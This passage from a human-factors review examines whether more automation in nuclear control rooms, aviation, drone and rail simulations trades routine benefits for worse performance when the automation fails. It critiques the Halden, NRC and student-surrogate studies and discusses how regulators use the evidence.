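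Both aids helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one, especially if they had the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Professional pilots showed very close to the full lumberjack pattern in this study. Jamieson and Skraaning list its setting as a full-scope simulator with complex scenarios, but their table includes only the benefit in routine conditions. The omission comes from the meta-analysis, which scored only manual work after a complete failure and so didn't count pilots following bad advice. However, Wickens and colleagues count bad advice as a failure when they discuss Halden.

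So the trade-off has appeared at least once among professionals in a realistic simulator. It is less clear whether the result carries over to a nuclear control room. Unlike a valve test, flying through ice requires continuous control, and following a wrong command can make things worse immediately. The icing aid also misled the pilots, whereas the Halden software did not mislead its crews. Designers should take the pilots' results most seriously for software that recommends or takes actions based on readings that might be false.

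### Do three weak trends add up?

Endsley's argument from trends is reasonable in principle. Several small studies can each miss significance and still provide good evidence together. Fisher's method is a simple way to check. One takes the natural logarithm of each p-value, adds them up, multiplies by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per study. For the three p-values she gives,

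−2 × (ln 0.16 + ln 0.07 + ln 0.14) = 12.9

With six degrees of freedom, this corresponds to a combined p-value of about .04, which would count as significant.

But the method requires every p-value to come from a test of the same prediction. The .07 from Cummings and Mitchell does not, because it reflects the active group's results, and the most automated group did as well as the manual group. Without that study, the sum is 7.6 with four degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is about .11.

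If both of the remaining p-values come from two-sided comparisons between two conditions, they can arguably be halved, because the differences were in the predicted direction, and the combined value then falls to about .035. Halving is doubtful for Calhoun and colleagues' value, since their experiment had three levels of automation and their participants were slow because they were checking the aid. The trends are compatible with the lumberjack effect, but they support it much less than Sarter and Schroeder's results do.

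### Later tests

*Impact of Automation* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2015) tested railway signallers in a simulation of their own job at three levels of automation. Signallers decide which route each train takes and set the signals and points to match. At the low level, the signaller was responsible for the movement of every train. At the medium level, trains followed predefined paths. At the high level, an automated agent set the routes using the timetable.

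Balfe and colleagues tested each level of automation in normal running and during disruption. In both conditions, signallers reported less workload as automation increased. Performance varied least between people at the highest level. The researchers saw a strong case for automation, though they thought a medium level might bring much of the benefit with less cost and complexity.

The workload result matches the lumberjack model's prediction and contrasts with Halden, where workload ratings did not change significantly. The disruption results are less relevant to the loss the model predicts, because the train service was disrupted while the route-setting software kept working. Wickens and colleagues could therefore raise the same objection they raised about the stuck valve. The experiment provides little evidence about what signallers would do if the software started sending trains the wrong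 way.

Later drone research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory raises a different problem for anyone using a single scale. Ruff and Calhoun describe a high-fidelity simulation in which people assigned new imaging tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones to carry them out. The experimenters set each of the two tasks to low or high automation and also varied how reliable the routing aid was. People finished both tasks faster when the levels matched than when they differed. They also did better on a third task, analyzing images, apparently because automating the first two left them more time for it.

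Participants had reported low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and harder tasks. Performance was again better when the tasks had matching levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun attributed this to mode errors, in which someone acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. If they are right, making one task less automated could do harm when a related task stays highly automated. A nuclear crew uses many automatic systems at once, so the effect of changing the procedure software may depend on how automated the other systems are.

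Another of the laboratory's experiments suggests that more automation does not always improve routine performance either. When an operator switched from one drone's camera to another's, an aid showed a virtual flight from the first location to the second. In a fully automatic version, the view paused above the new location for two seconds. In a semi-automatic version, the operator could look around from there and choose when to descend. The results favored the semi-automatic version. Ruff and Calhoun note that a longer automatic pause might work just as well, in which case the short pause would explain the result, not the degree of automation.

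A few other studies have involved people with relevant expertise but don't test the trade-off. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management*, compared pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a human-factors background as they supervised simulated drones, and found no significant differences among the groups. This is weak evidence that experience in a related job makes little difference, but it doesn't show how experts at the task itself would cope with a failure.

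Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim ran a simulator study at IFE in which licensed operators tried a new computer-based procedure tool for small modular reactors. They aimed to develop the tool, not to compare degrees of automation. The study shows that IFE still has the crews, simulator and software needed for a better version of the 2002 experiment.

The table lists these studies alongside the main Halden experiment. Apart from the two exploratory Halden studies, it includes only those that compared degrees of automation.

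| Study | Participants and setting | Automation | What went wrong | Bearing on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, 1998 | Full-scope nuclear simulator | Six scenarios that experts ranked by level | Different events in each scenario | None: level and scenario changed together |
| French simulator, 2002 | Probably six people, mostly engineers, working alone | Three degrees of procedure automation | Faults during procedures | Routine benefit; no significant loss, but low power |
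| Halden, 2002 | Eight licensed crews | Manual work and three degrees of procedure automation | A relief valve stuck open | No significant loss; awareness scores rose; routine work not measured |
| Halden, 2009 | Operators in a full-scope simulator | High only | System failures during plant start-up | No clear out-of-the-loop problems, but no comparison with less automation |
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Six military personnel outside their specialty | Three levels of drone routing | An imperfect aid | Slower at the high level because people checked the aid |
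| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | 12 students, officer trainees and military personnel | Four levels of drone scheduling | Unexpected events, including canceled targets | Worst at the second-highest level; no steady trend |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | 20 experienced controllers | Manual work or a conflict aid | An unreliable aid | Benefit when reliable; non-significant loss when not |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | 27 pilots | No aid, status display or command display | Inaccurate information about icing | Benefit when accurate; loss when not, especially with the command display |
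| Balfe and colleagues, 2015 | Railway signallers | Three levels of route setting | Disrupted train service | Less workload with more automation; software did not fail |
| Ruff and Calhoun, 2013 (task assignment and routing) | High-fidelity drone simulation | Low or high on each of two linked tasks | An imperfect routing aid | Matching levels mattered, so one scale may not be enough |

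## Whether students and simplified simulators can stand in for crews and control rooms

The Halden experiment differs from the student experiments behind the lumberjack effect in four ways that the phrase "more realistic" lumps together: how much the participants know, whether they work as a crew, how complex the task is, and how failures occur. Each difference could shrink or enlarge the harm automation does when it fails, and each could also make an experiment unlikely to detect harm that exists.

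### Four differences in one comparison

Expertise should help people recover when automation fails. A licensed operator who sees the reactor cooling too fast can suspect escaping steam, even after losing track of the valves. But automation can also harm experts in ways that it can't harm a student who learned the task that morning. The student has no long-practiced manual skill to forget and has not learned to trust the software by watching it work perfectly for years. If rusty skills and trust cause much of the harm, experiments on students will understate it.

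Working in a crew can reduce the harm from automation and make the remaining harm harder to detect in an experiment. Suppose one operator would miss a certain fault 20 percent of the time with little automation and 40 percent with a lot. If each of three crew members notices the fault independently, the whole crew misses it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³) with little automation and 6.4 percent (0.4³) with a lot. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to fewer than six, although the more automated crew is eight times as likely to miss the fault, compared with twice as likely for a single operator. In an experiment with eight of the more automated crews, there is a 59 percent chance that none would miss it. Real crews are less protected than this because three people who read the same message on the same screen can all make the same mistake.

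The complexity of a real plant can make a fault easier or harder to recognize. A stuck-open valve affects the pressure, the temperature and the amount of water in the reactor, so a crew that misses one sign may catch another. But each sign has other possible causes, and a crew handling several faults has less attention for each. Crews also work through a complex scenario in different ways, and the resulting spread in their times can hide a real delay.

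How failures occur also matters. When software stops, participants get a clue that they don't get when it acts on a false reading. Repeating a failure can hide harm that occurs mainly the first time.

The Halden experiment differs from a typical laboratory study in all four respects, so if the trade-off really was absent there, the comparison cannot show which difference removed it. Designers need to know, because a plant run by a single operator would lose any protection that crew members give each other, and a plant with newly trained staff may not yet have any protection that comes from expertise.

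To test whether students and simplified simulators can stand in for crews and control rooms, researchers need to change one thing at a time, for example by giving students and licensed operators the same versions of the same software in the same microworld. Researchers have compared students with operators, but mostly to answer a narrower question.

### Comparing students with operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests students in place of operators in a research program called the Human Performance Test Facility. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) explains that much of the NRC's control-room guidance rests on research from fields such as aviation and the military, which may not apply to nuclear plants. Operating crews are expensive and hard to recruit, so the NRC and the University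 of Central Florida trained students to play reactor operators on a digital copy of a control room.

In three experiments, students used desktop screens and touchscreens to do three kinds of task: checking (looking once at an instrument or control to confirm its state), detection (watching a gauge for a change), and response implementation (finding a control and operating it). Detection always produced the highest workload. A fourth experiment tested formerly licensed operators on both a full-scale simulator with analog panels and a digital simulator. A former operator on the research team acted as the crew's senior operator to keep participants' experiences as similar as possible.

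The researchers gave students simpler versions of the tasks and displays, an approach they called "equal but different". They cut the number of controls on the panels by 43 percent to make the work about as complex for students as the full panels were for operators (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*). The two groups showed similar workload, with some differences in the details. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Novices as models of expert operators* that students can stand in for experts to help identify safety concerns related to workload.

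That conclusion is reasonable for workload, but it has little bearing on the trade-off. The researchers adjusted the task to suit the students, so the similar results show that the adjustment worked, not that students would cope with a real panel as operators do. Because students lack knowledge of the plant, the experiments also left out tasks that depend on it, such as tracing a temperature drop to a stuck valve while a condenser pump is failing.

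A more basic problem is that these early experiments included no automation. Two groups can report the same workload in manual work and still respond very differently to automation. To test the lumberjack effect with students in place of operators, researchers would have to show that raising the DOA changes both groups' performance by similar amounts, in routine work and after a failure.

### Procedure automation with students

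The program later added automation. Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, and Watkins and colleagues both report an experiment on 45 students with no nuclear experience. Each student worked through two 25-step scenarios adapted from an emergency procedure for a complete loss of alternating-current power. In one scenario, the student had to approve or override the software at each step (management by consent). In the other, which had a higher DOA, the software went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time (management by exception). Students also watched 12 gauges and tapped any that fell below 20 percent.

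Students reacted faster with the higher degree of automation, in 7.3 seconds on average instead of 8.8. They also responded faster to the gauges, in 10.1 seconds instead of 12.5. Schreck and colleagues report the gauge difference as significant, but Watkins and colleagues report it as not significant, using the same data. The software had no part in the gauge task, so a faster response there suggests that students had attention to spare.

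Yet the students did not report less workload with the higher DOA. On a 100-point scale, their average workload was 25.4 with the higher DOA and 22.2 with the lower one, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ranged from a decrease of 0.7 points to an increase of 7.2. Ratings of time pressure rose significantly, from 19 to 28, perhaps because students had to keep track of how long they had left to override the software. The higher DOA did not change their trust in the software.

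More automation did not significantly reduce workload at Halden, or here with students in a simplified simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the Halden result as evidence against applying the lumberjack model to complex work, but the way a procedure system draws operators' attention may explain the result better than the complexity of the plant.

The experiment could also have tested failure performance. The software gave a wrong result on two checking steps in each scenario, so there would have been 90 chances to catch an error at each DOA if every student had finished. But the researchers analyzed only reaction times on the procedure steps. If they logged which errors students accepted, counting those errors would test whether management by exception made students more likely to accept one.

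The simulator would still limit what such a count could show. The researchers removed the model of the plant's physics to give every participant the same experience. In a real plant, a wrongly accepted valve position might soon affect the pressure, which would make the error more serious but also give the operator another chance to notice it.

Schreck and colleagues also compared the students who used management by consent with students in an earlier experiment without automation (69 students, judging by the published statistics). Average workload was lower with automation, at 22.5 compared with 30.9, as the lumberjack model predicts. But the article lists the earlier students as members of three-person crews and the later ones as working individually. Ratings of how much the work required understanding speech also fell, from 70 in the earlier experiment to 10 in the later one. Automating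 procedure steps is unlikely to explain all of that, so much of the fall in workload may come from having less to discuss with colleagues. Watkins and colleagues instead say that each student in the later experiment worked in a crew with two researchers who followed a script. Either way, the experiment did not test how a real crew catches its members' mistakes.

A follow-up experiment with 31 students had more failures, with six wrong results in each 45-step scenario. It used only management by consent and varied how precisely the software pointed to the right control, so it cannot show whether more automation makes failures harder to catch. Its measure of dependence on automation is also misleading for the checking steps, because it adds correct rejections of bad advice to correct acceptances of good advice. A student who followed all the advice would score 88 percent, while one who caught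 both errors and accepted the rest would score 100 percent and appear more dependent on the software.

### Three kinds of procedure in a microworld

Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, tested 27 people in the Rancor microworld, 25 of them from an intern program at Idaho National Laboratory. Each person used one of three kinds of procedure:

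- **Type I** showed the instructions on a screen, much like paper.
- **Type II** added plant data and checked the logic of each step.
- **Type III** also had built-in controls, so that people could operate the plant from within the procedure.

Participants watched a training video and practiced each scenario for three minutes. They then started up the reactor three times and dealt three times with a loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators.

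Workload fell as the procedures did more, from 5.8 to 5.1 to 4.7 on a 10-point scale. But with Type II, the simulated plant earned the most money during startup, and participants accidentally shut it down least often across both scenarios. Self-rated situation awareness during startup was also higher with Type II than with Type III. Hall and colleagues suggested that Type II might be the "sweet spot" for control rooms.

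The lower awareness with Type III fits the lumberjack model, but the questionnaire makes it hard to interpret. The questionnaire calculates awareness from how well people feel they understand the situation, how much attention they have available and how much the task demands. A low score can therefore mean that someone understood less or gave the task less attention.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks because the analysis treats repeated attempts by the same person as independent. For startup earnings, it reports F = 3.76 from 81 attempts by 27 people. If each person's three attempts correlate at 0.5, analyzing each person's average would give an F of about 1.9 (p ≈ .17). The evidence for a sweet spot is therefore weak. The procedures also never failed. The loss of feedwater was a fault in the plant, so it raises the same question as the stuck valve at Halden.

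Rancor could still help separate the effect of expertise from the effects of the other differences, because both novices and operators can use it. Hall and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2022) as showing that findings from students generalize well to licensed operators. Researchers could run both groups on the same three procedure types and make the software accept a false reading near the end. If more automation worsened the students' performance but not the operators', expertise would be the likely reason.

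Watkins and colleagues summarize two other nuclear studies. Qing and colleagues (2021) found that automated emergency procedures reduced workload compared with paper ones but also reduced situation awareness, as the lumberjack model predicts and contrary to the Halden result. Huang and colleagues (2006) found that resetting alarms automatically was faster and took less effort than doing it by hand, but experienced operators preferred the manual method. This preference resembles the complaints at Halden and suggests that experts can dislike automation even when it makes their work easier.

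### What a simple simulator leaves out

In 2019 Halden researchers tried a free simulator of a small modular reactor that the International Atomic Energy Agency had provided for teaching. *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research* (Blackett, 2023) describes a study in which two former operators, tested one at a time, each ran three simulated reactors. Handling several reactors at once seemed to increase their workload but did not appear to cause errors.

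The researchers then judged whether the simulator was good enough for further experiments, and concluded that its alarms would need extensive redesign. It had 16 visual alarms with no sound, and the sound system they added could not present several alarms from several reactors at once. The simulator also had no electrical systems, which ruled out many of the disturbances that make control-room work difficult.

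These gaps matter because Endsley and others expect automation to do the most harm when other work competes for the operator's attention. A simulator that cannot present several problems at once may make automation look safer than it is. But it also lacks many of the extra signs that help a crew find a fault in a real plant, which could make automation look more harmful than it is. Researchers therefore cannot correct for a simplified simulator by assuming that the error always runs in one direction.

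### Failures that come too often

Loft pointed out that most experiments present a fixed number of random failures, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when or why. More realistic equipment would not solve this problem. In the aviation and defense settings he had observed, the automation's reliability depended on circumstances, and experienced people learned to predict when they would need to step in.

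He also pointed out that most experiments, including the one at Halden, have several failures in one session, while people at work increasingly supervise automation that almost never fails.

| Experiment | Failures each participant or crew met |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control, Griffiths and colleagues | 6 in 30 conflicts |
| Student reactor operators, follow-up experiment, Watkins and colleagues | 6 in 45 steps |
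| Student reactor operators, consent or exception, Watkins and colleagues | 2 in 25 steps per scenario |
| Robotic arm, described by Wickens | 1 in 7 trials, after hours of practice |
| Halden valve test | 1 stuck valve in each of 4 scenarios |

By contrast, Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, puts the failure rates that nuclear process control requires at around one in a million.

Loft's two points have opposite implications, as he partly acknowledged. Experts who know when automation is likely to fail should cope better than laboratory results suggest, but people who have never seen it fail should cope worse. The Halden crews could use their knowledge of the plant to reason about the valve, which most laboratory participants cannot do. But they encountered the fault far too often to show how a crew responds when the software has worked for years.

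Experiments with a single failure are rare, and the results so far tend to support the lumberjack effect. In the robotic-arm experiment, the group with the most automation did worst on the one trial where the automation failed. Loft also counts Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers as a single-failure experiment, though the performance loss in that study was not significant.

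One reason for the shortage is the number of operators these experiments need. Each person can be surprised only once, so researchers must test different people at each degree of automation, which takes far more of them. Suppose 20 percent of crews miss a first failure with little automation and 40 percent miss it with a lot. An experiment needs about 82 crews at each of two degrees to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With crews of three, that comes to 492 licensed operators. Measuring response time would need fewer crews, but detecting a medium-sized difference would still take about 64 at each degree.

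A simulator laboratory is unlikely to recruit that many crews. A university can recruit that many students, but they have not spent years with the software or learned its weaknesses. Researchers can therefore study many first failures or study experts in a realistic setting, but rarely both in one experiment. As a practical compromise, several laboratories could give each licensed crew many fault-free tests followed by a single failure, and pool their results.

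### How regulators use the evidence

The question has become more pressing because companies are designing reactors that rely on more automation and fewer staff. The NRC finalized new licensing rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, in 2026 and is developing another set, Part 57, for microreactors and other designs whose accidents would have limited consequences. The NRC's slides *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) list alternatives to the minimum staffing requirements among the issues ahead, along with remote and autonomous operation. The agency is also revising its regulations on operators' licenses, according to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026).

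In a 2024 commentary on how regulators use evidence, Xing and Hughes Green agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning's main concern, writing that laboratory experiments on automation in simple multitask settings generally do not predict how people perform with automation in complex process control. This position is compatible with Hughes Green's work on the NRC's student experiments if students are used only to study workload on simple procedure steps, and nobody uses their results to predict how a crew will handle a failure.

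The NRC's specialists recognize the risks that the lumberjack model describes. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, warn that people can lose situation awareness when they rarely intervene, and that automation can lead to long quiet periods followed by sudden heavy demands. They say this pattern already occurs in current plants and expect it to be more pronounced in advanced reactors. They also expect that operators will need regular practice at manual actions they seldom perform.

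The NRC expects applicants to test their own designs rather than rely on a general model to predict how large these problems will be. In these tests, called integrated system validation, operators work through realistic normal and abnormal scenarios while observers check their workload and performance. The NRC adjusts the depth of its review to how novel the design is and how much safety depends on people. Part 53 separates plants that need operators to help control an accident from plants that do not. A slow response to an automation failure is much less dangerous if the plant can in fact control an accident without operators.

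This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a design will work, as Jamieson and Skraaning want. But validation tests whether crews perform acceptably with one finished design. It does not usually compare that design with a less automated one, so a safe control room can pass without any evidence of whether less automation would have made it safer. Like experiments, validation is also poorly suited to detecting rare failures, because a few crews in a few scenarios are unlikely to reveal a mistake that one crew in 20 would make.

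Evidence on how to divide work between people and machines is especially old. The NRC says in slides that its criteria for reviewing this division rely mainly on research and standards from the 1980s and 1990s, and it asks whether those methods suit new forms of autonomy. The 2014 meta-analysis and the Halden reanalysis can have had little influence on these criteria. The NRC has also asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit earlier data on how automation, self-checking and checking by colleagues affect human reliability in digital control rooms. Separating the effects of automation from those of colleagues' checks would help show how much of a crew's protection is lost when a plant cuts its staff.

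Bye, who works on the Halden project, asks whether people will still be able to intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have the necessary skills. A session of a few hours cannot answer these questions, whether the participants are students or professional crews. Plants that adopt procedure automation could begin to answer them by giving their operators the same simulated failure before they start using the software and again after a year or more of using it.
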